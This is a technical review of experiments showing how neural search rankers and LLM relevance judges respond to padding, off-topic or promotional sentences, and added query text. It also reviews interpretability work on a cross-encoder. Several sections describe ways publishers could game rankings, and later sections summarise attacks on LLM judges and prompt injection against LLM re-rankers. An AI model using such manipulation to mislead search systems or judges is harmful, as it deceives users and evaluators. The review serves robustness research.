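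Replacing text with the same number of words changes a document's content without making it longer. ABNIRML has one probe of this type, which swaps the correct answer in a passage for a wrong one of the same kind and word count, such as one person's name for another's. BM25 showed almost no net preference, with scores within 0.03 of zero. T5-large tended to score the true version higher, by a net 14% of pairs for people and 38% for organisations, while monoBERT's net preference for the true version never exceeded 9%.

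## Tests that add one non-relevant sentence

To test padding directly, MacAvaney and colleagues took a sentence from a passage that assessors had judged non-relevant, added it to the end of another passage, and compared the ranker's scores for the longer version and the original. They did this for each of the 9,260 judged passages in TREC Deep Learning and for 6,346 answers in ANTIQUE.

The scoring works as it does for matched pairs, so only score changes larger than the ranker's threshold $\delta$ count. A positive probe score means the ranker tended to score the padded version higher.

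| Ranker | TREC DL | ANTIQUE |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | −0.03 | +0.25 |
| LightGBM | +0.20 | +0.31 |
| SBERT | +0.34 | +0.38 |
| monoBERT | +0.26 | +0.08 |
| T5-base | +0.33 | +0.28 |
| T5-large | +0.27 | +0.30 |
| EPIC | +0.11 | +0.47 |
| ColBERT | +0.33 | +0.34 |
| ANCE | +0.39 | +0.41 |

LightGBM combines word overlap with other simple text features in a set of decision trees trained on clicks from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. SBERT is a dense model trained without relevance labels to recognise sentences with similar meanings.

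All the transformers favoured the padded passages on both test sets, but so did LightGBM, which is not a neural network. SBERT's scores are among the highest in the table even though it wasn't trained on relevance labels. The effect therefore doesn't seem to require a transformer or training on relevance labels.

The contrast with BM25 also depends on the dataset. On TREC Deep Learning, BM25 had almost no net preference, while the neural rankers favoured padding. On ANTIQUE, BM25 favoured padding too, and by more than monoBERT did.

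### What a score of +0.33 says about ranks

T5-base scored +0.33 on TREC Deep Learning, which means the passages that gained outnumbered those that lost by about 3,050, or 33% of the total. As with matched pairs, the same score could mean that about two-thirds gained and one-third lost, or that 33% gained and none lost. The difference matters to a publisher because adding a sentence risks lowering a passage's score only in the first case. MacAvaney and colleagues do not give the breakdown for this test, but they do give one for a test in which they replaced the whole passage with the query. EPIC scored only +0.08 on relevant passages in that test, with 1,321 gains and 1,129 losses among 2,501 passages.

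The probe score also doesn't measure how many places a passage moved. In *Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search*, Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly (2024) measured both preferences and rank shifts on BM25's top 100 passages for each of the 43 TREC queries. In one condition, they added text from passages that assessors had graded 0 or 1 for the same query. Adding it at the end gave a monoT5 preference of +0.43 for the altered passage and moved the passage up 8.5 places on average. Adding it at the start gave a preference of only +0.11 but still moved the passage up 7.5 places.

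For BM25 the two measures even pointed in opposite directions. Its preference was −0.20, so it scored most of the altered passages lower, but the average passage moved up by 0.9 places. Presumably many passages lost a little and a few gained a lot. (Parry and colleagues set $\delta$ to zero, so even tiny losses counted.)

An average over 100 positions can also hide changes near the top, where a publisher has the most to gain. The first-ranked passage can't move up, while the hundredth can rise 99 places. So +0.33 is good evidence that padding often raises T5-base's score, but weak evidence of how much traffic a publisher would gain.

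### How much the scores depend on the training run

Scores for edited text varied widely among the five retrained copies of monoBERT and EPIC, with average standard deviations of 0.112 for monoBERT and 0.171 for EPIC. The most extreme case was removing stopwords and punctuation from the passage, where one copy of monoBERT scored −0.33 and another +0.31.

MacAvaney and colleagues do not report the spread for the added-sentence test alone. It may be smaller than the average, which the stopword test raises. Without the stopword test, monoBERT's average spread would fall to roughly 0.08 to 0.10. Even so, monoBERT's +0.08 on ANTIQUE and EPIC's +0.11 on TREC Deep Learning could easily have been zero or negative with another seed. monoBERT's +0.26 and EPIC's +0.47 are probably too large for another seed to have reversed.

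The researchers used one released copy each of ColBERT, ANCE and the two T5 models, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between copies. The gap between T5-base (+0.33) and T5-large (+0.27) is therefore not good evidence of a difference between them. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, since all six transformers trained for ranking gave positive scores on both test sets. These 12 results aren't independent, though, because several of the models start from the same version of BERT and all of them were tested on the same two sets of queries.

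The probe score averages over passages, so queries with more judged passages count more. Assessors judged 582 passages for one TREC query and only 132 for some others, so the first query has more than four times the weight of each of those.

### Relevant and non-relevant passages

MacAvaney and colleagues write that adding a non-relevant sentence often raises the score of *relevant* passages. The results in the published paper do not show this directly, because they combine passages of all relevance grades, and 73% of the TREC passages had a grade of 0 or 1. Only their first preprint reports results for relevant and non-relevant passages separately. It also includes KNRM and C-KNRM, two older neural rankers that compare word vectors without a transformer.

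| TREC DL passages | Number | BM25 | KNRM | C-KNRM | LightGBM | monoBERT | T5 | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 0–1 | 6,759 | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.29 | +0.51 | +0.52 |
| Grades 2–3 | 2,501 | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.08 | +0.15 | +0.13 | +0.27 | +0.34 |
| All | 9,260 | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.24 | +0.43 | +0.46 |

The preprint supports the claim about relevant passages. Adding the sentence tended to lower their BM25 scores but raise their scores from monoBERT, T5 and EPIC. KNRM and C-KNRM, which are also neural models, behaved like BM25, so the difference is not simply between neural and lexical models.

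The preprint used different thresholds from the final paper, and apparently some different models, so these numbers can't stand in for the published ones. T5 scored +0.43 overall in the preprint, against +0.33 and +0.27 for the two sizes in the final paper. EPIC's score fell from +0.46 to +0.11, while monoBERT's barely changed. The preprint's two groups also don't quite average to its own totals (for BM25, they give about −0.01 instead of −0.03), perhaps because the researchers drew new random sentences for each run. The split is therefore better evidence for the sign of the effect on relevant passages than for its size.

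With every ranker in the table, padding helped non-relevant passages more than relevant ones. For BM25, this is probably because a relevant passage usually contains the query's words several times already, so one more use adds little to its score. The same sentence adds more to a non-relevant passage with few query words. Something similar may happen in the neural rankers, where an on-topic sentence could add much more to a passage that has little to do with the query than to one that already answers it.

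The TREC guidelines suggest that a good ranker should not score a relevant passage higher after this edit. In *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020), a passage gets the top grade if it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer, and the next grade down if the answer is "hidden amongst extraneous information". By that standard, a non-relevant sentence might lower a passage's grade but couldn't raise it.

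### Adding likely queries instead of a sentence

A companion test added text that was more closely tied to each passage. DocT5Query is a T5 model that reads a passage and generates questions the passage might answer. Search engineers use it to help BM25, since the generated questions often contain words that a user would type but the passage lacks. MacAvaney and colleagues added four generated questions to each passage and compared scores as before.

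| Ranker | TREC DL | ANTIQUE |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | +0.34 | +0.34 |
| LightGBM | +0.41 | +0.32 |
| SBERT | +0.33 | +0.17 |
| monoBERT | −0.22 | −0.42 |
| T5-base | −0.54 | −0.67 |
| T5-large | −0.60 | −0.68 |
| EPIC | −0.63 | −0.13 |
| ColBERT | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| ANCE | −0.47 | −0.37 |

BM25 scored passages higher with the extra questions, as expected. The six transformers trained for ranking scored them lower, although ColBERT's result on ANTIQUE is not statistically significant. These lower scores for longer passages are further evidence that length doesn't drive the added-sentence result. MS MARCO queries average 7.5 words, so if the generated questions are about as long, four of them add around 30 words, more than most single sentences.

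MacAvaney and colleagues summarise the two tests as showing that neural scores can fall when the added text is relevant and rise when it is irrelevant. This overstates the problem, because the generated questions are relevant only in that they share the passage's topic, and they give the reader no new information. When Parry and colleagues added text from passages that do answer the query (grades 2 and 3), monoT5 strongly favoured the longer version (+0.65).

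The drop more likely happened because a passage followed by four questions doesn't read like ordinary prose. In other tests from the same study, the transformers trained for ranking were sensitive to unnatural text. Shuffling the words of a passage gave −0.76 for T5-large and −0.38 for monoBERT. Shuffling hardly affected SBERT (−0.06), which scored passages higher when they had the extra questions. If this explanation is right, the non-relevant sentence drew no penalty because it was a normal sentence.

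The query's own words are unlikely to lower a passage's score. When the researchers replaced an entire passage with the exact text of the query, the preprint's monoBERT scored the replacement higher almost every time (+0.98), and T5 usually did too (+0.67). However, the generated questions are only guesses based on the passage, so for a non-relevant passage they will mostly be guesses at some other query.

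The preprint concludes from the drop in scores that neural re-rankers are not effective on expanded documents, but the test doesn't establish this. If a search engine expanded every document the same way, all the scores might fall together and leave the order much the same. The test does suit the case of a publisher, who would add questions to one page while the competing pages stayed the same.

### Where the added sentences came from

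Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, object that the non-relevant sentences in this experiment were still related to the query, because search systems had retrieved the text for that query before assessors rejected it. Someone promoting an unrelated product or message would have to add a different kind of text.

The objection assumes that each sentence came from a passage judged for the same query. MacAvaney and colleagues don't say this outright, but they write in the preprint that they sampled the sentence from a document with a relevance grade of 0. That probably means the same query, since a grade only exists for a passage paired with a query. The sample sizes fit this reading. On ANTIQUE, the test with generated questions covered 6,589 answers and the added-sentence test covered 6,346. Any answer can take an extra sentence, but 243 are missing, possibly because a few queries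 had no non-relevant answers to draw from. Drawing sentences from the whole test set would have avoided this shortage.

BM25's scores are stronger evidence. Adding text without query words can't raise a BM25 score, so BM25's +0.25 on ANTIQUE means that at least a quarter of the added sentences contained a query word. Very common words can't account for this, because BM25's scores hardly changed when the researchers removed stopwords from the passages. Sentences about unrelated subjects would seldom share the query's less common words, so a large share of the added text must have been close to the query's topic.

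The TREC guidelines define grade 0 passages as having "nothing to do with the query" and reserve grade 1 for passages that seem related but don't answer it. If these definitions are taken literally, the sentences added on TREC Deep Learning were off-topic.

But the way passages reached the assessors makes the literal reading doubtful. As Craswell and colleagues describe, assessors first judged the top ten results from each of the 37 systems submitted by research groups. Then a tool called HiCAL trained a classifier on the judgements so far and repeatedly picked the unjudged passage most likely to be relevant. Nearly every grade-0 passage therefore came from a system's top ten or from the classifier's picks. For a question about the maximum dose of aspirin, such a passage might give the dose of another drug. An assessor could fairly say that this has nothing to do with the query, but it would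 share much of the query's vocabulary.

The objection therefore seems correct for ANTIQUE and mostly correct for TREC Deep Learning, where the sentences were probably a mixture. A single sentence can also be less related to the query than the passage it came from.

This suggests that query words and length penalties could explain the whole result. Neural rankers give higher scores to passages with more query words when length is equal, and most lack a length penalty like BM25's. An added sentence that mentions the query's subject would therefore raise the score. For relevant TREC passages, the same sentence could raise T5's score and lower BM25's because only BM25 penalises the extra length. Comparing added sentences that contain query words with those that don't would test this. If the neural scores rose equally for both, query words would not be the explanation.

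### The warning about publishers

MacAvaney and colleagues warn that publishers could try to raise their rankings just by adding non-relevant content. The warning seems justified for query-related text. Publishers usually know which queries a page is meant to rank for, and they can easily write a sentence that is on topic but doesn't answer them. This requires no optimisation or access to the ranker.

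The experiment may understate what a publisher could do, because it added one randomly chosen sentence to each passage. A publisher could try several sentences, check the page's rank after each, and keep the best one. If the ranker raises some altered passages and lowers others, this would remove much of the risk that the added sentence lowers the page's rank.

BM25 gives limited protection when it only supplies the candidates for a neural re-ranker, because a lower BM25 score matters only if the page drops off the candidate list.

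The warning does not apply to all added text. When Parry and colleagues added text from passages judged for other queries, which is much closer to being off-topic, monoT5 tended to score the original passage higher (−0.30), and BM25 did so almost every time (−0.97).

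## Experiments that inject off-topic and promotional text

Parry and colleagues measured how many places a page would lose if its publisher inserted an advertisement. They altered BM25's top 100 passages one at a time and ranked the 100 again with the altered passage in place of the original. The rankers they tested were BM25, monoT5, ColBERT and the dense retriever Contriever.

The added text was relevant (from passages graded 2 or 3 for the same query), query-related (from passages graded 0 or 1 for the same query) or off-topic (from passages judged for other queries).

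### The cost of off-topic text at each position

The table gives the average number of places that a passage moved.

| Added text | Position | BM25 | monoT5 | ColBERT | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Start | up 5.2 | up 18.1 | up 16.8 | up 17.1 |
| Relevant | End | up 5.2 | up 15.9 | up 14.5 | up 12.4 |
| Query-related | Start | up 0.9 | up 7.5 | up 7.3 | up 7.6 |
| Query-related | End | up 0.9 | up 8.5 | up 7.7 | up 6.9 |
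| Off-topic | Start | down 18.1 | down 9.1 | down 5.8 | down 13.6 |
| Off-topic | Middle | down 18.1 | down 4.7 | down 1.5 | down 7.5 |
| Off-topic | End | down 18.1 | down 1.9 | up 0.3 | down 4.9 |

Adding off-topic text to the end of a passage lowered the passage's rank by about 18 places under BM25 but only about 2 under monoT5. Under ColBERT, it caused no loss on average. Parry and colleagues also mention a small improvement for monoT5, but their table shows a loss of 1.9 places. BM25 ignores word order, so its results are the same wherever the text is inserted.

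The gap between 18 places and 2 probably exaggerates the difference between the models. The 100 candidates are BM25's top results out of 8.8 million passages, so their BM25 scores are probably close together, and a small drop in score can move a passage down many places. monoT5's scores for the same passages should be more spread out, since some answer the query and many don't.

BM25 also penalises off-topic text more consistently than the neural rankers when measured by preference scores, which don't depend on this spacing. With off-topic text at the end, BM25 scored the altered passage lower about 99% of the time, compared with 68% for Contriever, 65% for monoT5 and 55% for ColBERT. Off-topic text usually lowers neural scores too, but it raised monoT5's score for about a third of passages.

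Text at the start of a passage seems to have more effect, whether it helps or hurts. Under all three neural models, off-topic text lowered passages the most when placed there, and relevant text raised them the most. Adding relevant text at the start is also riskier than adding it at the end. Under monoT5, it moved passages up 18.1 places at the start and 15.9 at the end, but the preference score for the altered passage was lower at the start (+0.43 instead of +0.65). Fewer passages gained places, so those that did must have gained more.

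### Promotional sentences fitted to the passage

For a more realistic test, Parry and colleagues used text promoting Finlandia vodka, Honda motorcycles, the MacBook, Russia and the Czech Republic. For each, they took one fixed sentence from edits that Wikipedia's editors had rejected as promotional. They also gave each passage to Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 and asked for a sentence that promoted the item using the passage's important keywords. The LLMs did not see the query, so a publisher could use the same method without knowing what people search for.

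The next table gives the average number of places lost.

| Promotional sentence | Position | BM25 | monoT5 | ColBERT | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Start | 17.0 | 12.9 | 9.6 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | End | 17.0 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Written by Llama 2 | Start | 12.3 | 9.1 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Written by Llama 2 | End | 12.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | Start | 10.5 | 8.7 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
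| Written by GPT-3.5 | End | 10.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

Under monoT5, moving the fixed sentence from the start of the text to the end reduced the drop in rank by about 8 places. Replacing it there with a sentence from Llama 2 reduced the drop by another 3, to 1.6 places. Using GPT-3.5 instead of the much smaller 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 made little difference.

The fitted sentences also did better under BM25, so part of their advantage comes from word matching. An LLM that reuses a passage's keywords will sometimes include the query's words by chance. Judging by the preference scores, about 21% of GPT-3.5's sentences raised the passage's BM25 score, compared with less than 1% of the fixed ones. Length doesn't explain the advantage, because BM25 normally penalizes longer passages, and the LLMs' sentences are roughly twice as long as the fixed ones in the examples Parry and colleagues print.

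Some of the fitted sentences read naturally. In a passage about high blood pressure, Llama 2 recommended vodka for relaxing after a day of managing the condition, which shows the harm such text could do. Others made no sense, like the claim that Finlandia vodka helps to make the perfect plastic bag for sous vide cooking. Tamber and Lin object that rewriting a promotion to suit the passage dilutes its message. A publisher who needs exact wording would have to use a fixed sentence, which lowered the passage's rank more, but still by less than 5 places under all three neural models when it was put at the end.

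None of these sentences raised a passage's average rank, which Parry and colleagues list as a limitation of the method. This limitation matters less to an advertiser who only wants to keep a page's existing rank.

### The attention bleed-through hypothesis

Why would off-topic text cost less at the end? Parry and colleagues propose an explanation that they call attention bleed-through. Attention is the part of a transformer that updates each token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. If a relevant sentence comes first, they suggest, some of its positive effect on the score carries over to the text that follows, so the ranker penalises that text less than it should. For a more relevant text $t_1$ and a less relevant text $t_0$, the hypothesis predicts

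$$S(q,\,t_1\oplus t_0)>S(q,\,t_0\oplus t_1)$$

where $S$ is the ranker's score and $\oplus$ joins two texts in the order shown.

One experiment used a separate embedding model to find the sentence in each passage most similar to the query, then inserted off-topic text directly before or after that sentence. Under monoT5, the passage lost 6.9 places when the text came before the sentence and 3.0 when it came after. The corresponding losses were 3.7 and 0.0 places for ColBERT, and 10.4 and 5.8 for Contriever.

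These results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit the simpler one that rankers give more weight to earlier text. Suppose a ranker averages the relevance of the two halves of a passage, with a weight of 0.6 on the first half and 0.4 on the second. If $t_1$ has a relevance of 1 and $t_0$ has 0, the passage scores 0.6 with $t_1$ first and 0.4 with $t_0$ first. The inequality holds even though nothing carries over from one text to the other. Extra weight on early text would also explain why relevant text gained the most places when it was put at the start.

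Off-topic text lowered a passage's rank less at the very end of the passage than directly after the key sentence. Under monoT5 the loss was 1.9 places instead of 3.0, and Contriever showed the same pattern. This suggests that being close to the key sentence does not protect off-topic text.

There is some evidence that the key sentence matters, though. Under monoT5, moving the off-topic text from before the key sentence to after it reduced the drop in rank by 3.8 places, more than half of the 7.2-place reduction from moving the text from the start of the passage to the end. MS MARCO passages average about 3.5 sentences, so if the model gave steadily less weight to text later in the passage, moving the off-topic text past one sentence should have made a smaller difference. This argument is weaker if the key sentence usually comes first, since moving the text past it would then also move the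 text away from the start. Overall, the experiment is convincing evidence that position matters but much weaker evidence about why.

### One random sentence in the top-ranked passage

For each of the 97 queries in the TREC Deep Learning tracks of 2019 and 2020, Tamber and Lin took the passage that a model ranked first, made five copies, and added a different random sentence from the MS MARCO collection to each. The sentences had at least five words, including a noun and a verb, but no intended connection with the query.

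Each altered copy was added to the collection alongside the original, which already had the highest score. A copy could therefore rank first only if the random sentence raised its score above the original's.

Suppose a ranker scores its top passage 0.98 and the next three 0.95, 0.93 and 0.90. Adding a random sentence to a copy of the top passage lowers the copy's score to 0.96, so it ranks second, behind the original. If the publisher had edited the page itself, the edited version would have replaced the original and still ranked first. The share of copies that rank first therefore understates how well a publisher would do by editing a page that is already at the top. It more accurately reflects how well someone would do by copying another publisher's page and adding a message.

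| Model | Start: ranked first | Start: in top five | End: ranked first | End: in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| monoT5-base | 0.4% | 57.3% | 16.7% | 96.9% |
| monoT5-large | 0.0% | 42.1% | 1.4% | 88.0% |
| RankT5-base | 7.2% | 74.4% | 14.2% | 97.3% |
| MiniLM | 0.4% | 62.5% | 6.8% | 92.6% |
| BGE-base | 2.5% | 34.2% | 6.8% | 59.6% |
| BGE-large | 8.7% | 56.3% | 10.7% | 76.3% |
| E5, fine-tuned | 9.9% | 66.4% | 23.1% | 83.7% |
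| E5, not fine-tuned | 3.5% | 33.2% | 15.9% | 53.8% |
| Arctic-base | 8.9% | 56.1% | 14.0% | 83.9% |

The first four models in the table are re-rankers, and the other five are dense retrievers. With the sentence at the end, monoT5-base ranked the copy first in 16.7% of trials and in the top five in 96.9%. With the sentence at the start, these figures fell to 0.4% and 57.3%. All nine models ranked the copy in the top five less often when the sentence came first, so the position effect isn't specific to the models that Parry and colleagues tested.

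A copy competed with 8.8 million passages under a retriever but only 100 under a re-ranker, so it probably had more close competitors near the top under a retriever. The retrievers' lower top-five rates therefore don't prove that they penalise random text more than re-rankers do.

Tamber and Lin did not test BM25, but under BM25 the copy would score below its original unless the random sentence contained one of the query's words. The copy could still stay in the top five if the next passages scored low enough.

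A rate of 16.7% means that, ignoring ties, monoT5-base scored the copy lower in 83.3% of trials, a preference of −0.67. Parry and colleagues found a preference of only −0.30 for off-topic text at the end, which means that about 35% of passages scored higher. The results probably differ because the studies altered different passages. A passage often ranks first partly because its wording happens to suit the model, so almost any change is likely to lower its score. An average passage from the top 100 has more room to improve.

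Even a 16.7% success rate could be enough for a publisher who tries several sentences. If each random sentence had an independent 16.7% chance of raising the score, ten attempts would give an 84% chance of at least one success. The real chance is probably lower, because some passages may lose score whatever the publisher adds.

Adding a second random sentence at the start made every ranker less likely to place the copy in the top five. For monoT5-base, the rate fell from 57.3% of trials to 34.8%. Offensive content made less difference. Tamber and Lin compared random sentences with potentially hateful ones of similar length, and copies with the hateful sentences usually reached the top five at least as often. BGE-large ranked the copy in the top five in 79.4% of trials with a hateful sentence and 70.1% with a random one. This isn't very surprising, since researchers train these models to find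 relevant text and don't directly penalise offensive text.

Nor were larger models consistently more robust. monoT5-large resisted the random sentence better than monoT5-base, but BGE-large resisted it less well than BGE-base.

### Adding the sentence to an LLM-written passage

A publisher can start with generated text instead of a page that already ranks first. Tamber and Lin also had GPT-4o write passages of about 50, 100 and 200 words that answered each query, and then added a random sentence at the start of each. monoT5-base ranked the altered 100-word passages first in 35.5% of trials and in the top five in 74.4%. The rates were 0.4% and 57.3% when a random sentence was added to the passage that the model had originally ranked first.

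Tamber and Lin suggest that LLM-written passages do better because they are coherent and complete. That may be part of the reason, but these passages also had no original to beat, because only the altered version went into the collection. In the test with existing passages, the altered copy had to beat its own original to rank first. This difference alone could explain much of the rise from 0.4% to 35.5%. It affects the top-five rates less, because the original takes up only one of the five places.

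With one LLM call and no knowledge of the ranker, a publisher could get a page that opened with an irrelevant sentence into monoT5-base's top five for about three-quarters of these queries.

### Adding the query to an unrelated passage

Publishers can also start with unrelated text and add the query to it. When Tamber and Lin added the query once to the start of a random passage, monoT5-base ranked the passage in the top five in 26.6% of trials. Repeating the query three times raised this to 61.2%. For BGE-base, the same change raised the rate from 1.6% to 42.9%, even though reaching the top five meant outranking nearly all of the 8.8 million other passages.

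Position also mattered. Adding one copy of the query to the end of a passage put the passage in monoT5-base's top five in only 3.7% of trials. Publishers trying to rank higher would therefore do better to put query words at the start and unrelated text at the end, as expected if early text has more influence on the score.

Most of the rankers were more likely to rank a passage highly when the text added to the query was nonsense than when it was a coherent passage on another topic. With the query repeated three times at the start, monoT5-large ranked a randomly chosen passage in the top five in 57.1% of trials, compared with 72.8% for a string of random words. Tamber and Lin suggest that a coherent passage about something else counteracts the query words, while random words give the model little other information.

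The method also worked far better when the query was a claim instead of a question. On Climate-FEVER, whose queries are claims about climate change, monoT5-large ranked a random passage first in 98.9% of trials after the claim was added to it once, compared with less than 5% on the TREC queries. This is probably because a passage that states a claim looks like evidence for it, while a passage that repeats a question still doesn't answer it.

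This is ordinary keyword stuffing, which also raises BM25 scores. The results therefore show that neural rankers are still vulnerable to it, not that they are more vulnerable than BM25.

Publishers more often start with a page that already ranks near the top. When Tamber and Lin added the query to the start of the fifth-ranked passage, the passage moved to first in 71.1% of trials under monoT5-large and 54.6% under BGE-large. It never fell below fifth under either model.

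### Why padding helped in 2022 but usually has a small cost here

In 2022, MacAvaney and colleagues found that adding a non-relevant sentence tended to raise neural rankers' scores, whereas the off-topic text in these later experiments tended to lower them. The results are compatible because the sentences added in the 2022 study were mostly close to the query's topic.

Parry and colleagues nearly reproduced the 2022 result when they added query-related text to the end of a passage. ColBERT's preference for the longer passage was +0.31, compared with +0.33 in 2022. When they added off-topic text there instead, ColBERT's preference fell to −0.09, and monoT5's preference also changed sign.

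Length is unlikely to explain the change, because both kinds of text came from the same collection, and passages judged for one query should be about as long on average as passages judged for another. Under monoT5, the topic of the added text made a difference of about 10 places. Neural rankers reward text on the query's topic even when it doesn't answer the query, and they penalise unrelated text only weakly. BM25, which has a length penalty, favoured both kinds of padding less.

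Neither study tested query-related text with the query's words removed, so it is unclear whether those words alone account for the text's effect on ranking. If the topic also matters, publishers could benefit from padding that doesn't look like keyword stuffing.

### Filler in every document

The padding test in *MultiConIR* seems to contradict the idea that re-rankers can largely ignore off-topic text. Each query has ten conditions, and each document has ten key sentences, one for each condition. The researchers compared pairs of documents that differed in a single sentence, which met its condition in only one document of each pair. A model won if it scored that document strictly higher.

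The researchers then inserted filler such as "The grass is green. The sky is blue." between the sentences of both documents. The averages below cover nine dense retrievers and three re-rankers.

| Models | Original documents | Padded to 512 words | Padded to 1,024 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retrievers | 68% | 60% | 55% |
| Re-rankers | 62% | 46% | 32% |
| BM25 | 26% | 25% | 25% |

The re-rankers' win rate may be only 32% because they often gave both documents the same score, having never processed the sentence that differed. Ties count as losses in this test. This explanation is more likely than the researchers' suggestion that longer inputs spread the models' attention too thinly, because distraction alone shouldn't push the win rate well below the 50% that random guessing would give.

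The results for individual sentences support this. In documents padded to 1,024 words, one of the re-rankers (bge-reranker-v2-m3) won 57% of comparisons when the third sentence differed but only 18% when the fourth did. In documents padded to 512 words, the sharp drop came around the sixth and seventh sentences. A 512-token limit would cut off the text at roughly these points, after allowing for a long query. The paper lists limits of between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens for the three re-rankers, so this explanation holds only if the software cut the inputs to less than those limits.

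Comparisons that depend on the first sentence avoid the problem, because every model should have processed that sentence. In these comparisons, padding to 1,024 words lowered the average win rate from 78% to 67% for the retrievers, but only from 75% to 71% for the re-rankers. Filler therefore affected the re-rankers less when both kinds of model could process the text that differed, as the re-rankers' design would suggest.

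### LLM relevance judges and re-rankers

An LLM relevance judge is a large language model prompted to grade how well a passage answers a query. Researchers and search companies increasingly use these judges in place of human assessors. A manipulation that makes them misgrade passages could therefore distort both the ranking and the tests that companies use to choose a ranker.

Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 8B grade passages on the four-grade scale that TREC assessors used. GPT-4o gave full marks in 53.2% of trials, and at least grade 2 in 97.9%, when a relevant passage began with one random sentence. The share of full marks fell to 30.6% when the sentence came at the end. Rankers, by contrast, penalised random text more at the start. A second random sentence at the start did not lower GPT-4o's grades, and the share of full marks rose slightly to 55.7%.

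Tamber and Lin treat a grade of 2 or higher as a successful attack, which seems too strict. The grading instructions allow for extraneous information at grade 2, so a good answer with a random sentence next to it can earn that grade. Full marks are harder to defend, because the passage is no longer dedicated to the query. But Tamber and Lin do not report how often GPT-4o gave the same passages full marks without the added sentence, so we can't tell how much the sentence lowered its grades.

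The missing baseline also makes it hard to compare the two judges. Llama-3.1 gave full marks in only 22.6% of trials with the sentence at the start, but this may be because it rarely gives full marks to any passage, rather than because it is more robust than GPT-4o. When the base passages were 100-word answers written by GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 gave full marks in 0.4% of trials and at least grade 2 in 95.3%.

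LLM judges are often generous even to unaltered text. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), four small open models gave between 45% and 67% of the TREC 2019 and 2020 passages a higher grade than human assessors had. When another LLM lengthened the passages without changing their meaning, those with low grades tended to gain marks, but some with high grades lost them. Rankers showed a similar pattern in 2022, when padding helped non-relevant passages more than relevant ones.

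Judges were much harder to fool by adding the query to an unrelated passage. GPT-4o almost never gave such a passage a grade of 2 or 3, even with the query repeated three times. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, report a larger effect with newer models. Adding the query to passages from the 2022 TREC track increased the share that GPT-OSS-20B overrated from 22% to 27%, and the share that Qwen3-32B overrated from 26% to 38%. (Their text gives lower starting rates of 19% and 23%, so the increases may be somewhat larger.)

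The results probably disagree because Vo and colleagues altered passages from a judged test set, many of which would already have been close to the query's topic, while Tamber and Lin used random passages. When Tamber and Lin added the query to passages that GPT-4o had graded 2, the grade rose to 3 in 46% of trials and fell in about 6%. Adding the query can apparently make a nearly relevant passage look relevant to a strong judge, but not an unrelated one.

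Adding query-related text may inflate relevance ratings even more than adding the query itself. Vo and colleagues added text that resembled a natural passage on the subject, after checking that it was non-relevant. Qwen3-32B overrated 35% of the resulting passages, compared with 29% when they added the query. They measured both rates after applying a filter meant to remove the injected text, so part of the difference may be because the filter detected copied queries more easily.

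There is less direct evidence about re-rankers built on current LLMs. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tests them with embedded commands to choose the attacker's document, which differs from padding. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) has the closest recent result on re-rankers. Relevant text alone reached the top five in over 99% of trials. That rate fell to 62% to 70% with unrelated instructions appended, and to 85% to 91% with the instructions blended into the text.

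## Inspection of model internals: why added text is penalised weakly

Neural rankers tend to reward padding on the query's topic, and off-topic text at the end of a passage usually lowers the passage's rank by only a few places. Researchers have looked for the reasons by examining the models' internal calculations. Most of this work examines how models represent word counts, length and position, and very little of it tests padding directly.

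### Patching

A transformer updates its token vectors in a series of layers, each with attention heads that move information between tokens. A head's activity may rise when a document has more query words, but that correlation would not prove that the score depends on the head. Activation patching tests for this dependence by swapping values between two runs of the model.

*Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu, 2025) explains the idea with a language model that completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France" and "London is the capital of" with "England". The researcher saves the model's internal values from the London sentence, then runs the model on the Paris sentence, replacing one component's value with the saved one. If the answer moves towards "England", that component carries information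 about the city.

With a ranker, the two inputs are the same query with a baseline document and an altered one. The effect of a swap is

$$\text{impact}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{altered}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Suppose the baseline scores 100 and the version with an extra query word scores 104. If swapping in one head's value from the second version raises the baseline's score to 103, the impact is 0.75, because that value alone produces three-quarters of the change.

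Path patching is a refinement that lets the swapped value reach only one chosen later component and keeps everything else fixed. A researcher can trace the route that information takes by repeating this step, working backwards from the score.

### A semantic variant of BM25 in MiniLM

Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, applied path patching to MiniLM, a 12-layer cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO. They took about 10,000 query-document pairs and added one word to the end of each document, either a repeat of a query word or a word with a similar meaning. For the document "Quebec is a small city in Canada", they added "Quebec" or "Toronto".

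They found three groups of heads, which work in this order (counting layers from 0):

1. Thirteen matching heads in layers 0 to 8 compare query tokens with document tokens. They give the most attention weight to identical words and some to related ones. Adding up a query token's weights over the document gives a soft term frequency, a count in which "Toronto" is worth a fraction of "Quebec".
2. Two heads in layers 8 and 9 spread the match information for the rarer query words across all the query tokens.
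3. Four heads in layer 10 collect this information at the start marker, from which the model computes its score. Three of them give more weight to rarer query words, and the fourth mostly covers common ones.

The model also needs a measure of how rare each word is. Lu and colleagues found one in the embedding matrix, the table that gives each vocabulary token its starting vector. They split the table into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength. A token's value in the strongest pattern had a correlation of −0.71 with its inverse document frequency, which is higher for rarer tokens.

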